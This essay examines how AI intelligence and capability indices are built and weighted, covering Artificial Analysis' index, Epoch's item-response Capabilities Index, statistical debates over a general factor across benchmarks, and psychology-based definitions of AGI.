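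A third of the weight on AA-Omniscience, or 5% of Artificial Analysis' index, is for not making things up. Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a rate of 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra. The improvement is worth about two index points, a third of Astra's six-point lead over Sol at the time. OpenAI had listed a similar improvement in GPT-5 under honesty. Artificial Analysis counts it towards intelligence, which is reasonable, but neither company's choice can be wrong without a definition of intelligence.

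A model's score on the index also depends on its settings. OpenAI's Astra scores 43 on version 5 at its lowest level of reasoning effort and 57 at its highest. When Anthropic's safety system flags a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic passes the request to another model. So in the run that Artificial Analysis published on September 1, Claude Opus models produced about 4% of the text that counted towards Fable's score.

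### Eight weeks, three rankings

The index had three different sets of weights between the start of September and the end of October:

| Version | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (until early September) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 66 | 61 |
| 4.3 (from September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 53 | 53 |
| 5.0 (from October) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50 | 57 |

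(Before version 5, Artificial Analysis called the first category "agents" and counted GDP.pdf as general.)

Fable's score fell by 16 points in eight weeks because the tests got harder. It scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 52.0% on its replacement, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The benchmark counts for 10% of the index, so this change alone lowered Fable's total by almost four points.

The order changed because the two models are good at different things. Artificial Analysis noted in September that Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. Version 5 dropped both SciCode and GDPval-AA, which is Artificial Analysis' adaptation of GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark missing from Astra's launch results. Astra had scored about 45 rating points below Sol on GDPval-AA and further below Fable. But Version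 5 also halved the weight of GDP.pdf, on which Astra had led.

Nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis wanted to help either company. It said in early September that it had spent months planning version 5 and had held back updates to keep the index stable during several big launches. It then brought some of the changes forward because models were improving so fast. It removed GPQA Diamond because the benchmark had become saturated. It also wanted more tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on. These made up 20% of the index in version 4.1 and 60% in version 5. The drawback is that outsiders can't read the questions and judge whether they are any good.

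These are sensible reasons for changing the tests, but they mean that scores from different versions of the index aren't directly comparable. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who shows the scores in an online gallery of models, records the date of each download because a difference between two versions may come from the tests as much as from the models. Artificial Analysis also reported that, with version 5, the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight model, the kind anyone can download, had grown from 3 points to 12. (It counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, although the developer had not yet released the weights.) The wider gap may reflect the private questions as well as the models, since tuning a model to public tests helps less in version 5.

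Turning index points into percentages is even riskier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* said the higher price of Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, bought a "5.7 percent performance gain" over Claude Opus 4.8. But under version 4.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced the same month, Fable 5 scored 60 and Opus 4.8 scored 56, a gain of 7.1%. Neither percentage measures how much better Fable 5 is, because a model could score zero on the index's tests and still have some ability.

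Artificial Analysis seems aware of the problem. Alongside version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its index, the ECI, for long-term comparisons of this kind. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. For each AI model, Epoch estimates a single number for capability, *C*. For each benchmark, it estimates a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The three together predict the model's score, as a fraction between 0 and 1:

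expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

The term exp(*x*) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the part inside exp is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model is expected to score above 50% and a less capable one below. The formula's graph is an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flattens near 0% and 100%.

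A benchmark's slope sets how steeply scores rise with capability in the middle of the curve. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of the puzzle environments in ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

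The curve also explains why saturated benchmarks provide so little information. According to the formula, an improvement from 140 to 150 would raise a model's ARC-AGI score by almost 50 percentage points. An equal improvement from 165 to 175 would raise the score by only one to two percentage points, because the model would already be getting nearly everything right.

Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that fit all the scores reasonably well. This lets it compare models that never took the same test. For example, an old benchmark and a new one might each have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A second model scores 73% on the old benchmark, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the new one, which puts it 10 points below the new one's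 difficulty. The new benchmark must therefore be 20 points harder than the old one. If a third model scores 50% on the new benchmark, it is 20 points above the old model, though they had no test in common.

In practice the scores are noisy and the links don't agree perfectly. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are in the informative range between 10% and 90%.

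### A scale with no zero and no unit

The benchmark scores don't determine where this scale starts, because the formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. For the model with a capability of 150 and ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4, that difference is 4.6. If Epoch added 1,000 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, the difference would still be 4.6 and every predicted score would stay the same.

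The size of a point is just as arbitrary. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving every slope would double the gap from 4.6 to 9.2 but change no predictions, since 0.21 × 4.6 equals 0.105 × 9.2.

Epoch therefore has to choose a scale, which it does by giving two well-known models fixed values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. The Celsius scale is similar, with 0 and 100 set at the freezing and boiling points of water. Had Epoch picked 100 and 200 instead, Fable 5's current value of 162.5 would be about 262. GPT-5 is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real scale and would be 100% above it on the other, so neither percentage measures how much more capable it is. The choice of scale doesn't affect the relative sizes of the gaps between models. On both scales, Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 is about 0.6 times GPT-5's lead over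 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These are some of the values that Epoch AI used in an analysis of data from September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's launch:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
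| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The top four models' scores are less than a point and a half apart, and each interval is about six points wide, so we can't tell from the data which model was the most capable. The two reference models have no interval only because Epoch fixed their values. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

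Scores also change slightly when Epoch adds data. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September data. This 0.9-point drop is small compared with Fable 5.1's 16-point fall on the Intelligence Index.

### Reading the trend

The ECI is most useful for judging whether progress has sped up. Epoch found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. The best models without this ability had gained 6 points a year, so progress on this scale more than doubled in speed. Epoch chose the size of a point, so neither rate is meaningful by itself, but the ratio between them doesn't depend on that choice.

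Epoch AI also roughly relates index scores to the length of task an AI agent can complete, measured in human working time. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of this length, which the evaluator METR measures as a "time horizon". If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

All this assumes that a point means the same thing at both ends of the scale. Epoch thinks that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection is mathematically correct. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale and replace the logistic curve with one that undid the stretching, without changing any predicted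 score or the order of the models. Recent models would then be further apart, and progress would seem to have accelerated more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, defends its curve mainly for its simplicity, assuming that scores rise roughly in line with capability except near the extremes.

The acceleration probably doesn't depend on the curve alone, because growth in METR's time horizon, which doesn't use the ECI's formula, also sped up in 2024. But Epoch put that acceleration at 40%, compared with 90% for the ECI in the same analysis, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much.

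The ECI's capability estimates also depend on which benchmarks Epoch chooses. It prefers ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Some scores come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones. Epoch tries to limit this by running tests itself and adding results from independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leading models than they are.

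A single number also hides what a model is good at. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model for programmers, and Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size, both came out on November 2, 2023. DeepSeek Coder has an ECI of 95.6 and Yi has 117.0, but a programmer couldn't conclude that Yi was the better choice. Epoch says that specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model might perform at the level of 160 in mathematics while its general value is 155.

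The formula assigns each model a single capability value whatever the scores look like, so researchers can't use it to test whether one number is enough to summarize them. They have to check that separately, for instance with principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns of variation in a table of scores.

### "Intelligence" and "capabilities"

The ECI makes the stronger assumption of the two indices, although "capabilities index" is the more modest-sounding name. In Dhar and colleagues' terms, a weighted average needs only breadth, whereas Epoch's formula has the same form as the hidden-property view, with *C* as the quantity inside the model. Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad underlying ability that is useful for many tasks. Epoch's website also uses the word "intelligence" once, in a remark that on a steep curve "a little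 extra intelligence goes a long way".

Artificial Analysis could remove "intelligence" from the name of its index and call the result an average score on nine tests of office work, programming, science and knowledge without changing any ranking. But the word affects how people read the results. In June 2026, when Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable, Artificial Analysis called Claude Opus 4.8 "the most intelligent available model" because it led the remaining models by one point. The company says that the index is mainly in English and text-based, that separate tests cover speech and other languages, and that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". It also says it is confident that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison of language models.

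Artificial Analysis also publishes "Capability Indexes", each for one profession or field. It weights these by how often each ability comes up in real work in that field, so an accountant who disagrees with the 30% for multi-step office tasks in the finance index can cite the work accountants do. The Intelligence Index is harder to argue with. It counts 40 hard physics problems twice as much as 657 office workflows, which would be odd if the weights followed real-world usage. The physics might deserve even more weight if the aim were to measure intelligence, but that depends on a definition that Artificial Analysis hasn't given.

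## Whether benchmark scores share one general factor

If the same models came top on every test, from hard physics problems to office workflows, the weights in an index would hardly matter, because any sensible average would put the models in nearly the same order. Such agreement is the best statistical argument for speaking of one "intelligence", and the scores largely support it. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks in its database and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. (A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and coding. This agreement is one of Epoch's reasons for giving each model a single number in its Capabilities Index.

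### Spearman's g

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even if the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, *g*, for general intelligence, contributed to performance on all the tests. Later researchers found the same positive correlations in many other tests and populations.

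Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical summary, the one number that best captures how people differ across a set of tests. Psychological g is a cause, some capacity in the brain that makes a person good at all the tests. Spearman thought of it as "mental energy", and others have suggested processing speed. Psychometric g is like a stock market index. When most shares rise together, the index describes the market well but doesn't cause the rise. The cause could be falling interest rates or good news from many separate companies, and the index would look the same either way.

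The case for psychometric g is strong. People's g scores help predict their education, job performance and health, and g scores from test batteries that psychologists built independently correlate above 0.95. The claim that g causes people's test performance is much more disputed, and the correlations alone can't settle it.

Neither kind of g, or general factor, is what people usually mean when they say that AGI has arrived. A general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of what the tests share. It is calculated from correlations, which describe how the members of a group differ from one another rather than how able they are. If every model gained ten points on every test, the correlations would stay the same. Even a group of very weak models can have a strong general factor.

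### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a dimension. A researcher first rescales the scores on each test to have a variance, a measure of spread, of 1, so the total variance across *K* tests is *K*. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights required to add up to 1. Each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible.

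The calculation is simple if every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, *r*. The best weights are then equal, and the variance of the first component is 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. Dividing by the total gives

share of the first component = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With five tests that all correlate at 0.875, the first component has a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 4.5. That is 90% of the total of 5, and the other four components have 2.5% each. The share for five tests changes with the correlation like this:

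| Correlation between every pair of tests | Share of the first component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.875 | 90% |
| 1 | 100% |

Even when five tests are unrelated, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance, and its share will be higher with only a few models because some tests will correlate by chance. Researchers therefore compare their result with results from random or scrambled scores. Some use factor analysis instead of principal component analysis. It is a related method meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. Percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

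### What researchers have found in AI models

One of the first large studies was by Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and cut 3,862 models down to 591 because many were near copies of each other. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. (They used factor analysis. By the formula above, a first principal component would have had at least 75%.)

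The tests were not very varied, which probably inflated these figures. All used text only, and many of the questions came from one large collection of exams. Three of the scores, all for factual knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Half of the tests also had more than 500 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring. Longer tests reduce the effect of luck and so raise correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

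Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". The scores might reflect only achievement on familiar kinds of problem, a possibility that Gignac had raised in *Defining Intelligence*. Ilić and Gignac wrote that this "remains to be determined", but Krakauer incorrectly reports that they concluded the scores reflect achievement.

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models of late 2025. More than half the scores were missing, and only 19 models had a complete set on five core benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and science. For those 19, the first component had 90% of the variance, the same as in the worked example. Krakauer then grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark:

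| Release dates | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, but its figure of 64% is very weak evidence that they broke up the general factor, because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer scrambled the scores of the seven models in the row above, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and with four models chance would produce such a figure more often. He presents the result as descriptive and says that he can't confirm a second factor.

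Krakauer has better evidence for a smaller fall. On all five benchmarks, the share dropped from 92% to 77% between the two middle groups of seven models each. He attributes this drop to developers starting to specialise. Saturation may also have contributed, because the remaining differences between models on a saturated test are largely noise.

Krakauer also argues that, once the general factor is accounted for, models trade one skill off against another. When he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this effect. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so subtracting it leaves roughly the difference between each score and that model's own average. Each model's differences add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on some tests must be below it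 on others. With five tests, the correlations would average about −0.25 even if no skill came at the expense of another.

Larger and newer studies still find a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred to describe the scores with a strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark.

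*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for judging current models. It uses Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from July 6, 2026, with complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first component explained 79% of the variance, and the second was smaller than random data would produce. This makes it unlikely that reasoning models have broken up the general factor, although the 64% figure seemed to suggest they had.

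Zhu also left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For the four benchmarks closest to paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. A single number is therefore a good guide to a model's score on another benchmark of the same general kind, though it loses some information.

The studies are not fully independent, because some share a data source. Zhu used scores from Artificial Analysis, as did Haznitrama and colleagues. Ilić and Gignac used scores from Hugging Face, as did Hardy and colleagues. Other kinds of test can give very different results. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, one factor explained only 47% of the variance, and three factors described the scores best. One benchmark correlated negatively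 with those most closely related to it, because models that readily refuse requests did well on the others and badly on that one.

Haznitrama and colleagues think the strong general factor is a sign that the usual benchmarks are redundant. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use with people and gave them to ten models. Overall scores on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of the standard benchmarks, but scores on one of the new tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a more varied set of tests might have a weaker general factor.

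### Why scores might rise together

The correlations could come from a general ability inside the models, but they could also arise because later models are better at everything. Among children aged six to sixteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. A table that mixes models from 2019 and 2026 will produce correlations in the same way. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks spanning a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more highly for this reason.

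Researchers can partly correct for age by measuring how far each model's score is above or below what its release date would predict. For Krakauer's 19 models, this correction reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the true change could range from a small rise to a fall of about 33 points.

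Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. According to Zhu, removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation in Kearns' data from 0.64 to 0.48.

A defender of g can answer that these corrections remove too much. If larger and newer models have more general ability, subtracting the effect of size or date removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Zhu accepts that the part he removed includes real progress. With the corrections, researchers can answer a narrower question: whether models of the same age or size that do well on one test also do well on others. On the evidence so far they do, but less consistently than the uncorrected figures suggest.

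Shared training data could also raise the correlations. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text that cover history, law, programming and mathematics. A developer with more or better text may improve a model's scores in all these subjects, even if the model learns each one separately.

Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they work on all of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

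Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. The first component was large and explained about half the variance. A weak second component favoured models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a similar pattern within a programming benchmark, where the second component separates models specialised for code from general-purpose ones. In both cases, the second component seems to reflect what the developers chose to work on.

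Which world we are in matters a great deal for predicting progress. In the deep world, a model that improves at programming should also improve at tasks its developer never considered. In the contingent world, the developer has to pay for each improvement separately, although a rich enough company could keep doing so for a long time. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they weren't trained on, to see whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks qualify.

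### Thomson's overlapping skills

Spearman's critics had a more radical explanation, which needs no general ability. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that Spearman's results were consistent with a general ability but equally consistent with its absence. He imitated mental tests by adding up dice throws, and tests that shared some of their dice had correlated totals, although no die influenced another.

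Suppose that models have 100 small skills, all independent, so that being good at one says nothing about the other 99. Each test draws on 80 of the skills at random, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths in those 80. Two such tests will on average share 64 skills, since 80% of the 80 skills in one test also turn up in the other. The expected correlation is the shared part divided by the whole:

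64 / 80 = 0.8

If each test draws on a fraction *p* of the skills, the expected correlation is about *p*. Five tests that each draw on 87.5% of the skills would correlate at about 0.875, and their first component would account for 90% of the variance. Krakauer found the same percentage in real models, but in this example no general ability produces it. The textbook chapter *A Sampling Theory of Ability* (online edition, 2016) covers cases of this kind in which Spearman's statistical criterion seemed to prove that a general factor existed.

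Nearly all the benchmarks in these studies require a model to read English, follow instructions, keep track of a problem and write an answer in the right form. These shared requirements make it more plausible that every test uses more than 80% of the same skills. A more varied set of tests, such as one that included driving or folding laundry, would probably produce lower correlations.

*Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable. It also shows how to estimate a person's overall ability from test scores under Thomson's model, so researchers who accept his explanation can still summarize ability with a single number. For an AI system, that number would describe roughly how many skills it has and how strong they are.

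Experiments might show whether one general ability causes all the scores, which correlations cannot, and they are easier to run on AI models than on people. Raising such an ability would improve every test, whereas in Thomson's model, training a single skill improves only the tests that draw on it.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any single scale of intelligence, since equally plausible formulas give very different totals. They think this is a particular problem for AI because it is likely to be "strange intelligence", with an unexpected combination of strengths and weaknesses. Human intelligence is "familiar" because people know roughly what else to expect of someone who is good at puzzles, but that knowledge comes from a single species. An image classifier can identify thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel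 compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a model has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in a person.

A defender of g can start from a point its critics concede, that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Scores on current benchmarks are strongly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data. If someone split 12 such tests into two groups of six and averaged each group, the two averages would correlate at about 0.96. Two people could therefore choose entirely different tests and still rank a broad range of models in nearly the same order. The choice of formula would be arbitrary, but it would make little difference for most models.

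This is a good reply for the usual benchmarks, but it doesn't cover the much wider range of goals and environments in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, which includes grasping objects and responding to emotional cues. Principal component analysis can't supply neutral weights for that range either, because its weights depend on which tests the researcher includes. For example, ten mathematics tests and one grasping test would produce a general factor that was mostly mathematics.

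The reply is also weaker for the models that companies most want to compare. Leading models are so close together that small differences in their strengths decide the order, which is why Fable 5.1 and Astra swapped places on the Intelligence Index when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Hardy and colleagues found something similar when they ranked their 4,000 models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

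## Definitions borrowed from human psychology

Spearman's g is the top level of Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most makers of human intelligence tests now follow. The second level has broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, and the third has more than 80 narrow ones, such as linking a name to a face. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one version of the theory, including smell, touch and muscle control.

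For years, AI researchers argued about general intelligence largely without using the literature on human testing, which already contained a definition of it. Krakauer finds this surprising. He credits Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues with explicitly claiming that large language models show a form of general intelligence.

Two later proposals borrow directly from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, takes its categories from CHC theory, which co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, presents its own list of abilities, based on psychology and neuroscience.

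Both teams defined general intelligence before doing any testing of their own, which most launch posts don't do. But they did so long after the models and the common benchmarks had appeared. When the CHC-based definition came out, GPT-4 was two and a half years old and GPT-5 was two months old, so everyone involved already had a fair idea of what these models were good and bad at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) usefully distinguishes CHC theory, which nobody designed to judge AI, from the tests, weights and pass mark, which people later chose for AI and need to disclose.

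### How correlations become abilities

CHC theory also began with measurement. Psychologists gave people many tests and looked for groups of tests whose scores rose and fell together. They then named the ability that each group seemed to measure.

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that people take a written vocabulary test, a spoken vocabulary test, a written puzzle and a picture puzzle. The two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.8, and so do the two puzzles, but every other pair correlates at only 0.4. A principal component analysis of the four tests gives these variances:

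first component: 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6, or 65% of the total

second component: 1 + 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.0, or 25% of the total

The first component weights all four tests equally and resembles g. The second separates people who are better at vocabulary from people who are better at puzzles, so a psychologist would probably conclude that knowledge and reasoning are distinct broad abilities. The other two components each explain 5% of the variance.

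Now suppose a group of AI models takes the same four tests, and some of the models handle only text well. The two written tests might correlate at 0.8, as might the spoken test and the picture puzzle, with 0.4 for every other pair. The percentages would be the same, but the second component would separate text from sound and images, so knowledge and reasoning would no longer appear as separate abilities.

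### The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. They divide these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and count an AI that scores 100% as an AGI.

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
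| General knowledge | Say what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
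| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story that the user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Multiply 9 by 10 by 11 quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

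Some of the tasks come directly from human testing. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, for example, a person uses feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. The test represents "adaptation", which is worth one of the ten points for reasoning. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation and got two of the four points for induction.

The framework specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend rephrasing questions in case a developer has trained a model on something close to the test. This makes the framework less vulnerable to saturation than an ordinary benchmark. However, it relies on the assessor's judgement, so two people could give the same model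 different scores.

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of those points, and images and sound, on which GPT-4 scored zero, account for ten. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, rather than someone with a college degree. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean 57% of an ordinary graduate's ability. Their score table has no row for people, so readers can't see what a typical well-educated adult would score.

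The scores are also out of date. The *A Definition of AGI* website gives results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but no later model, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on the original table. The framework therefore had no score for GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive began to say that AGI had arrived, although that argument needed a score on a definition from the previous year.

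### What an average hides

Suppose that one model scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, while another scores 90% in all ten. Their averages are equal:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 and (10 × 90) / 10 = 90

If the zero is for long-term memory, the first model can't remember anything from one day to the next, however capable it is otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case, writing that a model with a score of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and that the total "could be misleading". They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. They provide the total, called the AGI Score, for convenience and advise people to report all ten domain scores as well, but most people quote the total.

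A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives 0 to the model with a zero and 90 to the model with even scores. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' analogy of a mind as an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

The geometric mean would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0, hiding all the progress between them. If GPT-5 earned one point out of ten for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 49, which would look like half the distance to AGI, while its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 58.

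*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a compromise, based on the idea that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. In people, an extreme deficit in one domain usually causes serious problems in everyday life. The measure uses a family of averages with an exponent, *p*. To calculate one, raise each domain's score to the power *p*, average the results, and then raise that average to the power 1/*p*. The lower the exponent, the more a weak domain pulls the score down:

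| Exponent | Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | Ten domains at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 66 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 90 |
| Approaching 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 90 |

The measure plots the score over a range of exponents, rather than using a single one, and takes the area under the curve. Someone still has to choose the range and the domains. McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities combines long-term storage and retrieval, while *A Definition of AGI* separates them, as newer versions of CHC theory do. Merging them would leave nine equally weighted domains and raise GPT-5's ordinary average from 57% to 61%.

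The right exponent depends on how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Models compensate for their lack of long-term memory by taking very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, and they search the web to reduce factual errors. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience, and that a search engine can't replace a memory of private conversations.

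A sceptic could answer that people also rely on notebooks and calendars without losing points for it. How much a lack of memory matters depends on the work. A model may not need memory to answer a customer's question in two minutes, but it does to manage a six-month project. No single formula suits both, which is a good reason to follow the advice to report all ten scores.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* avoids the problem by applying the definition strictly. If AGI has to match a well-educated adult across the whole profile, any large gap disqualifies a model, so GPT-5 falls short and there is no need to calculate a total score.

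### DeepMind's ten faculties

Shane Legg, the last author listed on DeepMind's proposal, had collected definitions of intelligence with Marcus Hutter almost twenty years earlier. He also came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper.

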